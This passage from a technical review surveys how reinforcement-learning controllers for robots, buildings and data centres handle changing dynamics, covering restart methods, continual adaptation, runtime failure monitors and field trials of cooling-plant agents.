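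DARLING keeps learning and detection separate. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode in which the agent chooses actions at random. It uses the results only to test whether the average reward or any transition probability has changed, and restarts the learning algorithm if one has. For decision processes with finitely many states, its regret provably grows as slowly as possible, apart from logarithmic factors, provided that changes are far enough apart and every relevant state is reachable. In experiments by its developers, DARLING outperformed the existing methods, including under gradual drift.

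The method suits small problems, because even with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps per episode, it must keep 8,000 records of rewards and 800,000 records of transitions. Random probing would also be dangerous beside a ledge, where an inspection would be safer.

*DAL* (2025) and *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) apply the same combination of a detector and an ordinary learning algorithm to bandits. The 2026 paper reports better results than rival methods in nine kinds of bandit problem.

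Restarts can also discard too much of what an agent has learned. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an earlier algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, for restarting on a fixed schedule and forgetting everything each time. Their partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced dynamic regret by up to 91 per cent compared with RestartQ-UCB.

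### Restarting or adapting

Updating an existing solution after one part of the environment changes can take nearly as much computing time as solving the whole problem again. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove this in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* for the smallest possible change, in which some probability moves from one next state to another for one action in one state. In the worst case, the time needed to update the value estimate is almost proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof relies on a widely accepted conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles.

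A small change can have such wide effects because it may raise the value of one state and so change the best action in almost every other state. Adding an action is much easier because the old actions remain available and keep their effects.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be preferable to updating, and Gerogiannis and colleagues cite the result as a reason to study restarts. But it only weakly supports restarting a physical system, because the theorem is about the worst-case computing time of an algorithm that already knows exactly what changed. After a drift alarm, data from the changed system is usually scarcer than computing time. The old policy can also be a good starting point. For example, an agent that has learned to cool a building will need only small corrections if the pump becomes slightly weaker.

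### Relearning a building controller every week

Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, updated an existing policy instead of training a new one from scratch. They simulated a three-storey university building using 20 months of its records. Every half hour, the agent could raise or lower the target temperature of the supply air by up to 2 °F. Its reward depended on how much energy it saved relative to the building's existing rules and how close the air was to the temperature occupants requested.

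They propose a falling reward as the trigger for relearning, but in the experiments they relearned every week regardless. Each week, they did the following:

1. They moved a three-month window of training data forward by one week.
2. They updated three neural networks, which predict heating energy, cooling energy and whether the heating valve is open. They kept the early layers, which extract general features from the data, and retrained only the later ones, which follow changes over time.
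3. They continued training the previous policy in the updated model.
4. They evaluated the new policy on the following week.

Over 31 weeks, the relearning controller saved an average of 301 kBTU (88 kWh) a week compared with the existing rules, while a static controller saved 30 kBTU. Both saved about the same amount of cooling energy. The difference came from heating, where the relearning controller saved 112 kBTU a week and the static one used 161 kBTU more than the existing rules.

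One cold spell in October explains much of this. The static controller had last trained in warmer weather and kept the supply air too cool, so heaters elsewhere in the building had to compensate. During the cold spell, the static controller increased heating energy by 65 per cent, while the relearning controller reduced it by 6 per cent. The relearning controller also failed when the cold arrived, and recovered only after its next weekly update. A drift alarm could have shortened that delay, but would have left less than a week of cold-weather data for retraining.

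The comparison probably overstates the benefit of relearning, because a static controller trained on a full year might have coped with October. In the office building described earlier, the policy trained on all the historical data did best. Naug and colleagues also calculated the energy use with models fitted to past data. They acknowledge that such models can be wrong about unfamiliar actions, so they kept the policy close to the existing rules. They did not compare weekly relearning with retraining after an alarm.

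### Learning without interruption

An agent can also learn after every step, without a monitor to trigger retraining. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) describes Stream-AC, an algorithm that updates its networks from each transition and then discards it. Common algorithms store transitions and learn from many at once, which averages out unusual ones. Stream-AC instead rescales its inputs and rewards and limits each update. If $u$ is the raw update to a weight and $v$ is a slowly fading record of its largest recent size, the weight changes by $\alpha u/v$. Since $v \ge |u|$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step.

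One experiment tested Stream-AC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The friction between the robot's feet and the floor switched between 2.0 and 0.02 every 2 million steps, for 20 million steps, with no signal to the agent. Averaged over 60 runs, Stream-AC's performance recovered after every switch. Its average return late in each period also rose from the first to the fifth visit to each floor, by about 850 on the high-friction floor and 1,000 on the slippery one.

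Elsayed and colleagues compared Stream-AC with two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO. SAC, which stored the last million transitions, learned well at first but collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. PPO, which stored 2,048, did not collapse but recovered less well than Stream-AC. Old transitions probably contributed to SAC's initial failure, because they came from the floor before the switch. They cannot explain why SAC still performed badly after new data had replaced them, and Elsayed and colleagues do not identify the cause.

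This is good evidence that an agent can adapt to large, repeated changes in dynamics without detecting them. It is weaker evidence against fixed policies with monitors, because the experiment included neither a fixed policy nor a restart after an alarm. Each floor also lasted 2 million steps, or about 28 hours at 20 actions a second. Repeated falls over that time are harmless in simulation but might break a real robot.

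### Repairing a policy and its certificate

Alarms can supply training data as well as a reason to retrain. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, used them to repair a policy together with its barrier function, a safety certificate similar to the one described earlier but with the opposite sign. Their function $B$ should be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $B$ is not negative, it should also satisfy

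$$\frac{dB}{dt} + B \ge 0,$$

so that $B$ can fall towards 0 but never below it. A system that meets all three conditions never reaches an unsafe state.

The monitor flags each state in which the system is unsafe or one of the conditions fails. Yu and colleagues added these states to the training data and retrained the policy and the certificate, both neural networks. They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones and measured the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe region.

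| Policy | States flagged | Time in safe states | Time meeting the condition on $dB/dt$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Repaired using unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Repaired using certificate violations too | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |

Retraining with the certificate monitor gave a better policy from fewer flagged states. This monitor can flag a drone that is heading for a collision but still has time to turn, whereas a monitor that records only unsafe states misses the earlier mistake that led to them.

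Yu and colleagues repaired a policy that was faulty from the start. They introduced no drift and could run the simulator as often as they needed. Retraining after drift would require either a corrected simulator or many risky runs on the real system. The method also does not guarantee that the repaired policy is safe, because the certificate's condition still failed about 9 per cent of the time. Yu and colleagues recommend the method only for policies that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

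### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm does not identify which part of the simulator is wrong. In the cooling example, the model predicted a temperature change of $0.5 - 0.02u$ per step, where $u$ is the valve opening in per cent. Suppose the real change at an opening of 30 per cent is now 0.08 °C instead of −0.10 °C. A weak pump could explain this if it made the true change $0.5 - 0.014u$. Extra heat from new equipment could also explain it if the true change were $0.68 - 0.02u$. Both explanations fit at 30 per cent, but with the valve fully open the room would cool by 0.90 °C per step with the weak pump and by 1.32 °C with the extra heat. If the engineers correct the simulator for extra heat when the pump is at fault, they will retrain the policy in a simulator that overestimates how much the plant can cool the room on a hot day.

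More data would distinguish the explanations, but a fast alarm leaves the engineers with very little data. In that example, the monitor raised its alarm after three steps. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.05 °C and the policy varies the valve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Estimating the valve's effect with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 156 steps, or 13 hours. If the operator deliberately varies the valve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same estimate takes about six steps. A short planned test can therefore provide more information than days of ordinary operation, provided the occupants can tolerate it.

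Engineers also have to decide how much old data to keep. With a three-month window like the one Naug and colleagues used, only about 8 per cent of the data is new a week after a change, and the rest may describe a system that no longer exists. But if engineers discard the old data, the policy can lose its ability to handle conditions that will return, as happened with the second policy in the office building. If a pump has weakened, engineers can keep the old weather records and use them in a simulator that models the weakened pump. They can also store the old policy in case somebody repairs the pump.

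The new policy then needs testing before it takes control. Naug and colleagues retrained theirs away from the building partly to leave time for such checks. Testing a policy only in the simulator that trained it cannot reveal the simulator's errors, so the engineers should hold back some data collected after the change and check the simulator's predictions against those data.

Real trials give stronger evidence but can take too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs end in a violation, engineers need about 300 independent runs without a violation. If each run lasts a day, that takes ten months, but in the earlier example the next harmful change would arrive after six months on average. A short trial with the fallback controller ready to take over is more practical, alternating daily between the old and new policies if both are safe. The monitor also needs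 a new baseline, because its record of normal behaviour comes from the old policy.

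## Robot experiments: policies that adapt and monitors that go out of date

Retraining after an alarm can take days, which is too slow for a robot that has just stepped onto ice. Engineers can instead train a policy in advance to handle many dynamics, so most changes need no alarm. Several research groups have tested this approach on walking robots. But a policy that compensates for a fault can also hide it, and a monitor built for one policy may stop working when engineers change the policy or its task.

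### Training for a range of conditions

In domain randomization, the simulator varies settings such as friction, load and motor strength during training. The policy has to do well across the whole range, so it learns actions that tolerate differences between the simulator and the real machine. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, point out that this makes the policy too cautious, because it gives up performance in each condition to be acceptable in all of them.

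The earlier example of a position that drifts away from the centre illustrates this. Suppose the position follows $x' = 1.2x + ku$, where $u$ is the command and the motor strength $k$ may be anything from 0.6 to 1. The best single compromise is $u = -1.5x$, which leaves the system at 30 per cent of its previous distance from the centre after one step if $k$ is at either extreme. A controller that knew $k$ could use $u = -1.2x/k$ and reach the centre in one step.

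The controller can work out $k$ from its own recent motion. If the position was 0.5, the command was −0.75 and the next position is 0.15, then

$$k = \frac{x' - 1.2x}{u} = \frac{0.15 - 0.6}{-0.75} = 0.6.$$

With random disturbances, the estimate would need several steps.

### Rapid motor adaptation, step by step

Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks to make this kind of inference for a walking robot. Their method, rapid motor adaptation (RMA), works as follows:

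1. The simulator describes each situation with 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground.
2. One network compresses these into eight numbers. The policy receives the eight numbers along with the robot's joint positions and speeds, its tilt, its foot contacts and its last action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and the compressing network together.
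3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of motion and commands. The simulator supplies the correct answers. During this training the policy acts on the module's own imperfect estimates, so the module also learns from stumbles.
4. On the real robot, where nobody knows the 17 numbers, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy issues 100 commands a second.

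All the networks stay fixed after training, so RMA is still a fixed policy. The robot walks differently on oil because the eight input numbers change.

In simulated tests with constantly changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes with RMA and 62.4 per cent with domain randomization alone. A policy that received the true conditions succeeded in 76.2 per cent, so having to estimate them lowered the success rate only slightly. When the module estimated the physical quantities instead of the compressed numbers, the success rate was only 56.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues explain that different physical causes can have the same effect on the motion, and the policy needs only enough information to choose the right response.

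They then ran the policy on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, without further training. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent, although the simulator had contained no stairs. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) also combines domain randomization with an estimate of this kind, for a four-legged robot that carries an arm.

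### Robot results from 2026

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to changes in the robot's own body. A module uses 0.4 seconds of motion to estimate how far each joint can move and how much extra mass the robot carries. A policy trained by reinforcement learning takes these estimates as input.

The researchers tested the policy on a 15.7 kg Unitree Go2, with ten trials per condition. In some trials they restricted the three joints of the front right leg to a fraction of their normal range, and in others they put battery packs on the robot's back. They compared it with the same policy given a fixed description of a normal Go2. The figures below are converted from the paper's normalised scores.

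| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation | Average distance without (m) | Average distance with (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg joints at 30% of range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Leg joints at 10% of range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Extra 2.5 kg | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Extra 5 kg | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

With so few trials, a difference such as 7 against 3 could be chance, but adaptation helped in all four conditions. However, the comparison is biased towards adaptation because the other policy was acting on a false description of its body. A policy trained to be robust without any such description might have done better. Li and colleagues also tested a policy that maps recent motion directly to actions, but only in simulation, where it generally did worse than their method. They imposed the joint limits through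 software, which makes the limits more regular than those of a bent or jammed leg.

A different approach changes the policy while the robot runs. TEMPO, the method in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026), uses the critic, a network that estimates action values during training and that engineers often discard afterwards. TEMPO keeps the critic fixed and stores recent observations, giving priority to those with low estimated values. Every 128 steps, it adjusts the policy to raise the critic's estimates for these observations. It needs no reward signal on the robot.

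This has the problem described earlier, that value estimates learned under the old dynamics may be wrong after a change. TEMPO partly guards against it by also favouring actions for which the critic predicts a wide spread of returns, so that the policy does not rely too heavily on a few overconfident estimates. Only tests can show whether the critic is still accurate enough, and in those run by Alfarra and colleagues it usually was.

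In one experiment, researchers attached weights of 3 and 2 kg to the left legs of a real Go2 robot and let the policy adapt for four minutes. They then measured how closely the robot followed five speed commands, with five three-second trials for each. The score improved for every command, and the average rose from 89.8 to 98.7, still well below the maximum of 150. The trials were too short to show whether the robot would stay upright for an hour.

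Alfarra and colleagues found larger gains in simulation, including with a heavy load on slippery or rocky ground. Most of those policies had trained on flat ground without domain randomization, so they had more room to improve. But TEMPO also improved a policy that already used RMA, so the two methods can complement each other. RMA responds within a second, while TEMPO takes minutes but can change the policy in ways its training did not prepare it for.

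### Changes outside the training range

Alfarra and colleagues argue that domain randomization requires engineers to list the possible changes in advance, simulate each one accurately and cover the combinations. Ten settings with five levels each give almost 10 million combinations.

A policy can succeed outside its training range and fail inside it. Kumar and colleagues trained RMA with loads of up to 6 kg, yet the real robot usually carried 12 kg, its own body weight. Li and colleagues' training range covered the 5 kg load and both joint restrictions, but the robot failed half of the trials with the load and seven of ten with the tighter restriction. Engineers therefore have to test the conditions they care about on the robot, even if the simulator included them.

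Training with faults may also not be enough by itself. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) compared two policies in simulation. Both trained with randomly weakened joints, but one also received a measure of each joint's health, and it consistently did better. Engineers using that policy on a real robot would need to measure joint health while the robot runs, so a policy that copes with faults can depend on a system that detects them.

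Monitors trained in a randomized simulator have the same limit. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates whether a two-legged robot can still avoid a fall. The monitor hands control to a balancing policy if the state appears unrecoverable for the walking policy or if the estimate is too uncertain. In simulation, this consistently reduced falls after pushes, most clearly when the walking policy had noisy or missing sensor data. The paper predicts a much lower failure rate on a real robot, assuming that the robot's dynamics lie well within the randomized range and that its sensors are less noisy than the simulated ones. Wear in a joint may make that assumption false.

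### How adaptation can hide a fault

Successful adaptation removes the symptoms that an operator normally notices. Suppose the motor in the example above only accepts commands between -1 and 1. At full strength, it can bring the system back from anywhere within 5 units of the centre, because at 5 units its strongest push only just cancels the outward drift. At 30 per cent strength, that limit shrinks to 1.5 units.

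In calm conditions, a controller that keeps estimating $k$ sends larger commands and still returns the system to the centre. But if a push moves the system 2 units from the centre, the weakened motor can't bring it back, although the original motor could have done so easily.

Kumar and colleagues' test on oil shows part of this effect on a real robot. When the robot started to slip, its steps became irregular and two of the eight estimated numbers changed. It then recovered roughly its normal rhythm, but its knee motor worked harder than before, and the estimates did not return to their earlier values while the surface was slippery. After the recovery, a monitor could have detected the change from the motor effort or the estimates, but not from the rhythm of the steps alone.

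The ground changed suddenly in this experiment, but an operator would worry most about a fault that grows over weeks, which none of these robot experiments tested. Alfarra and colleagues made conditions steadily worse in simulation, and TEMPO kept the reward higher than a simpler method did. Their experiment had no monitor, so it does not show whether one would have detected the worsening conditions while TEMPO kept the reward higher.

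A monitor can use the internal estimates with little extra computation, since the robot already produces them. Engineers could record them during normal operation and raise an alarm if they drift from their usual values or approach the edge of the training range. Li and colleagues chose to estimate physical quantities on the real robot partly because a person can inspect them. For example, an estimated extra mass of 6.5 kg would be a clear warning for a policy trained with at most 7 kg.

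RMA's compressed numbers are harder to interpret, and a slippery floor and a weak motor may produce similar values. The module also always returns eight numbers, even when the simulator never included the cause of the fault. A separate check on prediction errors would help because it does not require the fault to match a simulated cause.

### Monitors tested on real robots

At least one research group has tested a monitor on a physical robot running policies from a simulator. Munn and Tidd (2026), in *RAPT*, designed their monitor for humanoid robots, because a policy that looked reliable in simulation can fail without warning and damage the hardware. It detected 89 per cent of the anomalies across 78 hardware trials, with fewer false alarms than other monitors fast enough for the robot's control system. That figure combines all the anomalies, with no separate rates for wear, extra load or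 damage, the changes that matter most for drift.

In simulation, Munn and Tidd compared monitors at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent of normal runs, a much stricter standard than in many of the simulation studies described earlier. Their system also uses a language model to suggest the cause of a failure afterwards. In a set of difficult cases, the model chose the correct cause from 21 categories 75 per cent of the time. Its suggestions could help engineers decide what to inspect or which part of the simulator to correct.

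Many other hardware tests of monitors use robot arms whose policies learned by imitating people. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a monitor that combines checks on action consistency and task progress detected over 97 per cent of previously unseen failures across simulated and real tasks. In the simulated tests in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), thresholds set from successful runs under normal conditions still worked after something bumped the camera, but on a real robot that started from unfamiliar positions, thresholds set separately for each environment worked better. To set these separate thresholds, an operator would need new successful runs whenever the environment changed.

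### A monitor trained on human interventions

People who supervise a robot can supply the data for updating its monitor. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, trained a failure predictor on the moments just before a person took control. The predictor could learn from these moments without the robot having to actually fail.

The monitor uses a learned dynamics model to predict 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. It alerts a person if the predicted states are far from anything in the original demonstrations, or if a classifier predicts failure in at least five of the last ten steps. The person then watches and decides whether to intervene. After each round of work, the researchers retrained the policy, the dynamics model and the classifier on all the data collected so far.

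A real robot arm and a human working together packed coffee pods successfully in 83.5 per cent of attempts in the second round and 92.5 per cent in the third. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method for requesting help, reached 50.9 and 57.5 per cent with a similar number of interventions. In a gear-assembly task, the rates were 80.0 and 82.9 per cent, against 62.0 and 70.0 for ThriftyDAgger. These rates include human help, so they do not measure how well the policy worked alone.

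The monitor's labels for when the robot was failing only roughly matched human labels. Of the time steps that either the monitor or the human marked as failing, both marked about 21 per cent in the coffee task and 26 per cent in the gear task. This overlap was higher than for the three earlier methods compared. Exact agreement on timing may matter less than requesting help early enough.

The first round required a person to watch continuously, and only one person took part in each task, so the classifier may have learned that person's habits. In later rounds, people watch only when the monitor alerts them, so if it misses a new kind of failure, there may be no intervention for it to learn from. Occasional random checks by a human could reveal such failures. Liu and colleagues also note that they tested slow tasks in which mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A person could not take over from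 a falling robot in the same way.

### Updating a monitor after every run

Liu and colleagues' monitor stays the same until the next round of retraining. Jadhav and colleagues developed Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF) to update a monitor after every run. The monitor is used on vision-language-action policies, which control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. These policies learned from human demonstrations, so the results apply only indirectly to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

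Before deployment, the researchers train a small network to predict from the policy's internal signals whether the current run will fail. They then keep all of it fixed except the last layer, which computes the risk score as a weighted sum of 130 numbers. After run $e$, the monitor learns whether the run succeeded and chooses new weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k \le e} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c \in k}\big(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\big)^2 + a\,\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2,$$

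leaving out a small stabilising term. Here $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $z_c$ contains the 130 numbers at one moment $c$ of the run, and $n_k$ is the number of such moments. The factor $\rho = 0.999$ makes old runs count slightly less. The last term pulls the weights towards their original values $\bar\theta$, which prevents a few early outcomes from changing the monitor too much.

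For example, suppose a monitor has a single input that is 1 throughout a run in a dark room and 0 otherwise. The input's original weight is 1 because every dark run used to fail. After somebody installs a better camera, only 2 of the next 10 dark runs fail. With $a = 10$, and ignoring the reduced weight of old runs, the new weight is $(2 + 10)/(10 + 10) = 0.6$. After 40 dark runs with 8 failures, it falls to 0.36, and it continues to approach the new failure rate of 0.2.

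The alarm threshold moves only after successful runs, since an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. To aim for false alarms in 10 per cent of successes, SFF raises the threshold by 0.045 after each false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after each success without one. These changes cancel if one success in ten has a false alarm. After $N$ successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to lie within $21/N$ of the target. That is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 successes but 21 for 100, so the guarantee is loose at first. It also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor detects.

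In one set of tests, when the threshold was updated after failures as well as successes, correct alarms kept raising it until the monitor detected only 29 per cent of failures. The monitor detected 94 per cent when the threshold was updated only after successes.

### Simulated drift in light, cameras and wear

Jadhav and colleagues first tested SFF on simulated robot arms while they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera or imitated wear. They used AUROC to measure how well each monitor separated failed runs from successful runs of the same task. SFF's AUROC was 0.021 to 0.050 higher than the frozen monitor's on four of the five test suites. On the suite chosen in advance as the main test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement just reached zero. The fifth suite showed no clear difference.

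SFF also did better than a detect-and-reset monitor on all five suites, by 0.024 to 0.082. That monitor retrains on recent runs when a statistical test detects drift. In the suite used to design SFF, the test detected changes a median of 17 runs late. Resetting also discards useful knowledge. When the researchers reset SFF's last layer at the exact moment of each change, its ranking got worse on every test suite.

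The results for wear, which are the most relevant to changing dynamics, were mixed. When the robot's fingers lost friction, SFF improved on the frozen monitor by 0.030 and 0.046 in two suites. When the robot's movements became weaker, SFF was slightly worse in both suites that included this fault, by 0.011 and 0.012. Much of the overall gain came from cases where the camera's view changed.

False alarms averaged 8 to 9 per cent of successes, close to the target. They rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when the light was dim and the objects were recoloured at the same time. A monitor that works well after each of two changes alone may therefore fail when both happen together.

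### Recorded runs on real arms

The researchers then used 434 recorded runs of four vision-language-action policies on real SO-101 robot arms. They replayed each run through the policy that had controlled it to recover the internal signals that SFF needs. They switched to a different task or policy version without signalling the change to the monitor. The table gives the average AUROC over the four policies after the switch.

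| Monitor | AUROC after the switch |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.536 |
| Reset when a test detects drift | 0.543 |
| Full reset at the true switch | 0.613 |
| Retrained on all past runs, every 20 runs | 0.625 |
| SFF | 0.656 |

The frozen monitor had an AUROC of 0.62 before the switch, so it lost most of its ability to rank failures. This is partly because each task had its own version of the policy, and the monitor was receiving signals from a network that was new to it. However, for one of the four policies, the frozen monitor performed about equally poorly before and after the switch.

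The detect-and-reset monitor did only slightly better than the frozen one because of the test conditions. Its drift test needed 30 runs for comparison, but in many cases the switch came after only 15, and the test raised an alarm for just one of the four policies. A full reset at the true switch is a fairer baseline for SFF, since an operator often knows when the task changes. SFF's advantage over that reset was only 0.044. Jadhav and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

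SFF also needed time to improve. In the first ten runs after a switch, it ranked failures no better than the frozen monitor, with both at an AUROC of 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, SFF had reached 0.71 while the frozen monitor remained at 0.51. Before any switch, SFF scored lower than the frozen monitor (0.56 against 0.62) because updating from a few outcomes added noise to a monitor that already suited the task. An operator who expects few changes may do better with a frozen monitor.

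The recordings contained no deliberate change in the physical dynamics, such as a worn joint or a heavier load, so they do not test SFF against the drift that concerns most operators of walking robots or cooling plants. Replaying a run is a reasonable way to test a monitor that only observes, but it cannot show what would happen if an alarm changed the robot's behaviour. The researchers also had only five runs for setting each initial threshold, which is too few to measure a realistic false-alarm rate.

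SFF also needs a report of whether each run succeeded. Removing half of the outcomes from the real recordings lowered its AUROC by 0.060, and reversing a fifth of the outcomes lowered it by 0.036. Outcomes are also lost when an alarm stops the robot, because nobody can observe whether the run would have failed. In simulation, stopping half of the runs that raised an alarm lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019. If every alarm stopped the robot, the monitor would never receive evidence that an alarm had been false, and its threshold could only fall.

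## Deployed systems: cooling plants, networks and industrial control

Commercial systems run for months, during which equipment wears, seasons change and engineers update the software around the agent. The best-documented examples cool buildings and data centres or choose the quality of streamed video. Their operators report energy savings and picture quality but say little about drift, so the reports are better evidence of what learned controllers can achieve than of how well operators monitor them.

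### Two cooling plants with daily retraining

The cooling plants in the background section served a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested their agent at each site for three months. They had no accurate simulator and less than a year of operating records. Their agent uses ten neural networks that predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that must stay within limits, such as water temperatures. Every five minutes, the agent does the following:

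1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey the fixed rules for the equipment.
2. It uses the networks to predict the results of each combination.
3. It rejects a combination if the average prediction for any limited quantity, plus the standard deviation among the networks, is over the limit.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagree. On 5 per cent of steps, it tries a promising combination that the networks are less sure about.

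For example, suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F. If the networks predict 44.6 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, the agent allows the settings. If the standard deviation is 0.6 °F, the average plus one standard deviation is 45.2 °F, and the agent rejects them. The agent therefore becomes more cautious when the networks' predictions differ more. This protects against drift only if the predictions differ after a change, and in the PEDM experiments the networks often seemed to make the same wrong prediction.

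The plant ran on its ordinary rules by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before it would accept the agent's settings. It switched back automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. It also switched back if the agent produced no settings, either because of a software fault or because no combination passed all the checks. Either company could also turn the agent off by hand, and only Trane could turn it back on. Unlike the Simplex arrangement described earlier, this design does not keep the plant inside a region that engineers have proved safe.

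Some of these handovers occurred without any danger because the constraints contradicted each other or were stricter than the building needed. Luo and colleagues found such constraints several times and worked with Trane to relax them. A count of handovers would therefore have to separate these cases from real faults.

The policy changed over time because the engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data collected up to then. They eventually left out the data collected under the ordinary control rules, although there was about ten times as much of it as there was from the agent. Those rules had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on that data could predict accurately from the state alone and learned to ignore the actions.

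The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time in a recorded situation. They might raise a chiller's target temperature by half a degree and compare the predicted change in energy use with what cooling specialists expected. They combined a few dozen such checks into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. Drift monitors can have the same weakness, because a dynamics model with small errors may never have learned what a setting does and so cannot detect a change in that setting's effect.

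To measure energy savings in the day-by-day comparison, Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch between the agent and Trane's rules, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It stayed within the limits about as often as Trane's rules, which the engineers had tuned beforehand.

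The tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. The agent saved more energy in cool weather and at low loads, so its savings over a whole year might differ. The savings also grew during the trial. Daily retraining, software fixes and cooler weather may all have contributed, and Luo and colleagues could not separate their effects.

### Drift in the cooling plants

Luo and colleagues also describe how the plants changed. Mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature sensors slowly lose their calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Engineers also made several changes during the live experiments to the software that carries out the agent's commands. Repairs and updates can alter the dynamics as suddenly as a fault.

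The agent learned to compensate for some of these errors. In one case, a chiller's internal sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F water in the main pipe.

If an agent has learned to compensate for a miscalibrated chiller sensor, its commands could become wrong once a technician recalibrates the sensor. The same command would then produce water at 47 °F, two degrees above the limit. Retraining on all the past data might correct this only slowly, since after 60 days under the agent, one new day would make up less than 2 per cent of the data. The networks might detect the change sooner from the current sensor readings, and a large enough violation would return control to the ordinary rules. But the engineers would know the date of the repair in advance, so they could switch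 the agent off and check its model without waiting for an alarm.

Automatic checks detected many data problems, such as missing readings, and filled short gaps. The engineers found other problems only by watching the agent closely or by noticing that it was no longer controlling the plant, so in practice the handover served as an alarm. Luo and colleagues do not report how many handovers occurred, how many followed a real change in the plant, or how long the faults had lasted before the handover.

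### Airflow control in Meta's data centres

Since 2021, Meta has used a policy trained in a simulator to control how much air the fans supply to the servers in one of its data-centre regions. The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from the building's design, the weather and the servers' power consumption. Starting from recorded conditions, Meta simulates different airflows and trains the policy to choose those with the best reward. Engineers can also simulate conditions that the data centre has never experienced, which partly prepares the policy for unusual weather.

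Over the first few years of the pilot, the policy reduced the fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their limits. It compares the policy's airflow with the setting from the building's original software but does not describe a trial with alternating days like the one at the Trane sites, so changes in weather or server load could account for part of the reductions.

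In August 2026, Meta said it had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. It restated the savings reported from the pilot but gave no figure for the fleet. Most of its newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling, so an airflow policy would not apply there.

Meta does not explain in either account how it checks for drift, what takes over if the policy fails, or how often it updates the policy and the simulator. These details matter more when a company extends a policy to many sites, because an error in a shared simulator could affect all of them at once, while equipment wear at one site would affect only that site.

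### A data-centre policy trained on operating records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies entirely on past operating data, with 20 months from one server room and 15 months from another, both in a commercial data centre in China. Every five minutes, the policy sets the fan speeds and water-valve openings of up to 11 cooling units.

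A policy that learns from records may choose an untried action because it overestimates that action's value. Zhan and colleagues therefore penalise actions during training if they differ greatly from the recorded ones. They also penalise actions for which two models are inconsistent, one predicting how the state changes and the other reversing that change. They use these models only in training, whereas the ACTI detector described earlier uses a similar pair to score transitions in operation.

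The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. Until the last stage, the remaining units kept their ordinary controllers. Introducing a policy gradually limits the damage it can do, but it can also hide problems, since the other units may work harder to make up for the policy's poor decisions.

In tests between January and December 2024, the policy reduced the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21 per cent. When it controlled all the units, the saving was equivalent to about 1 per cent of the servers' energy use. This figure excludes the equipment that supplies the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves further, which could shift some of the work to that equipment. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the water's temperature or the pumps' speed, but they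 checked for only two days in each room.

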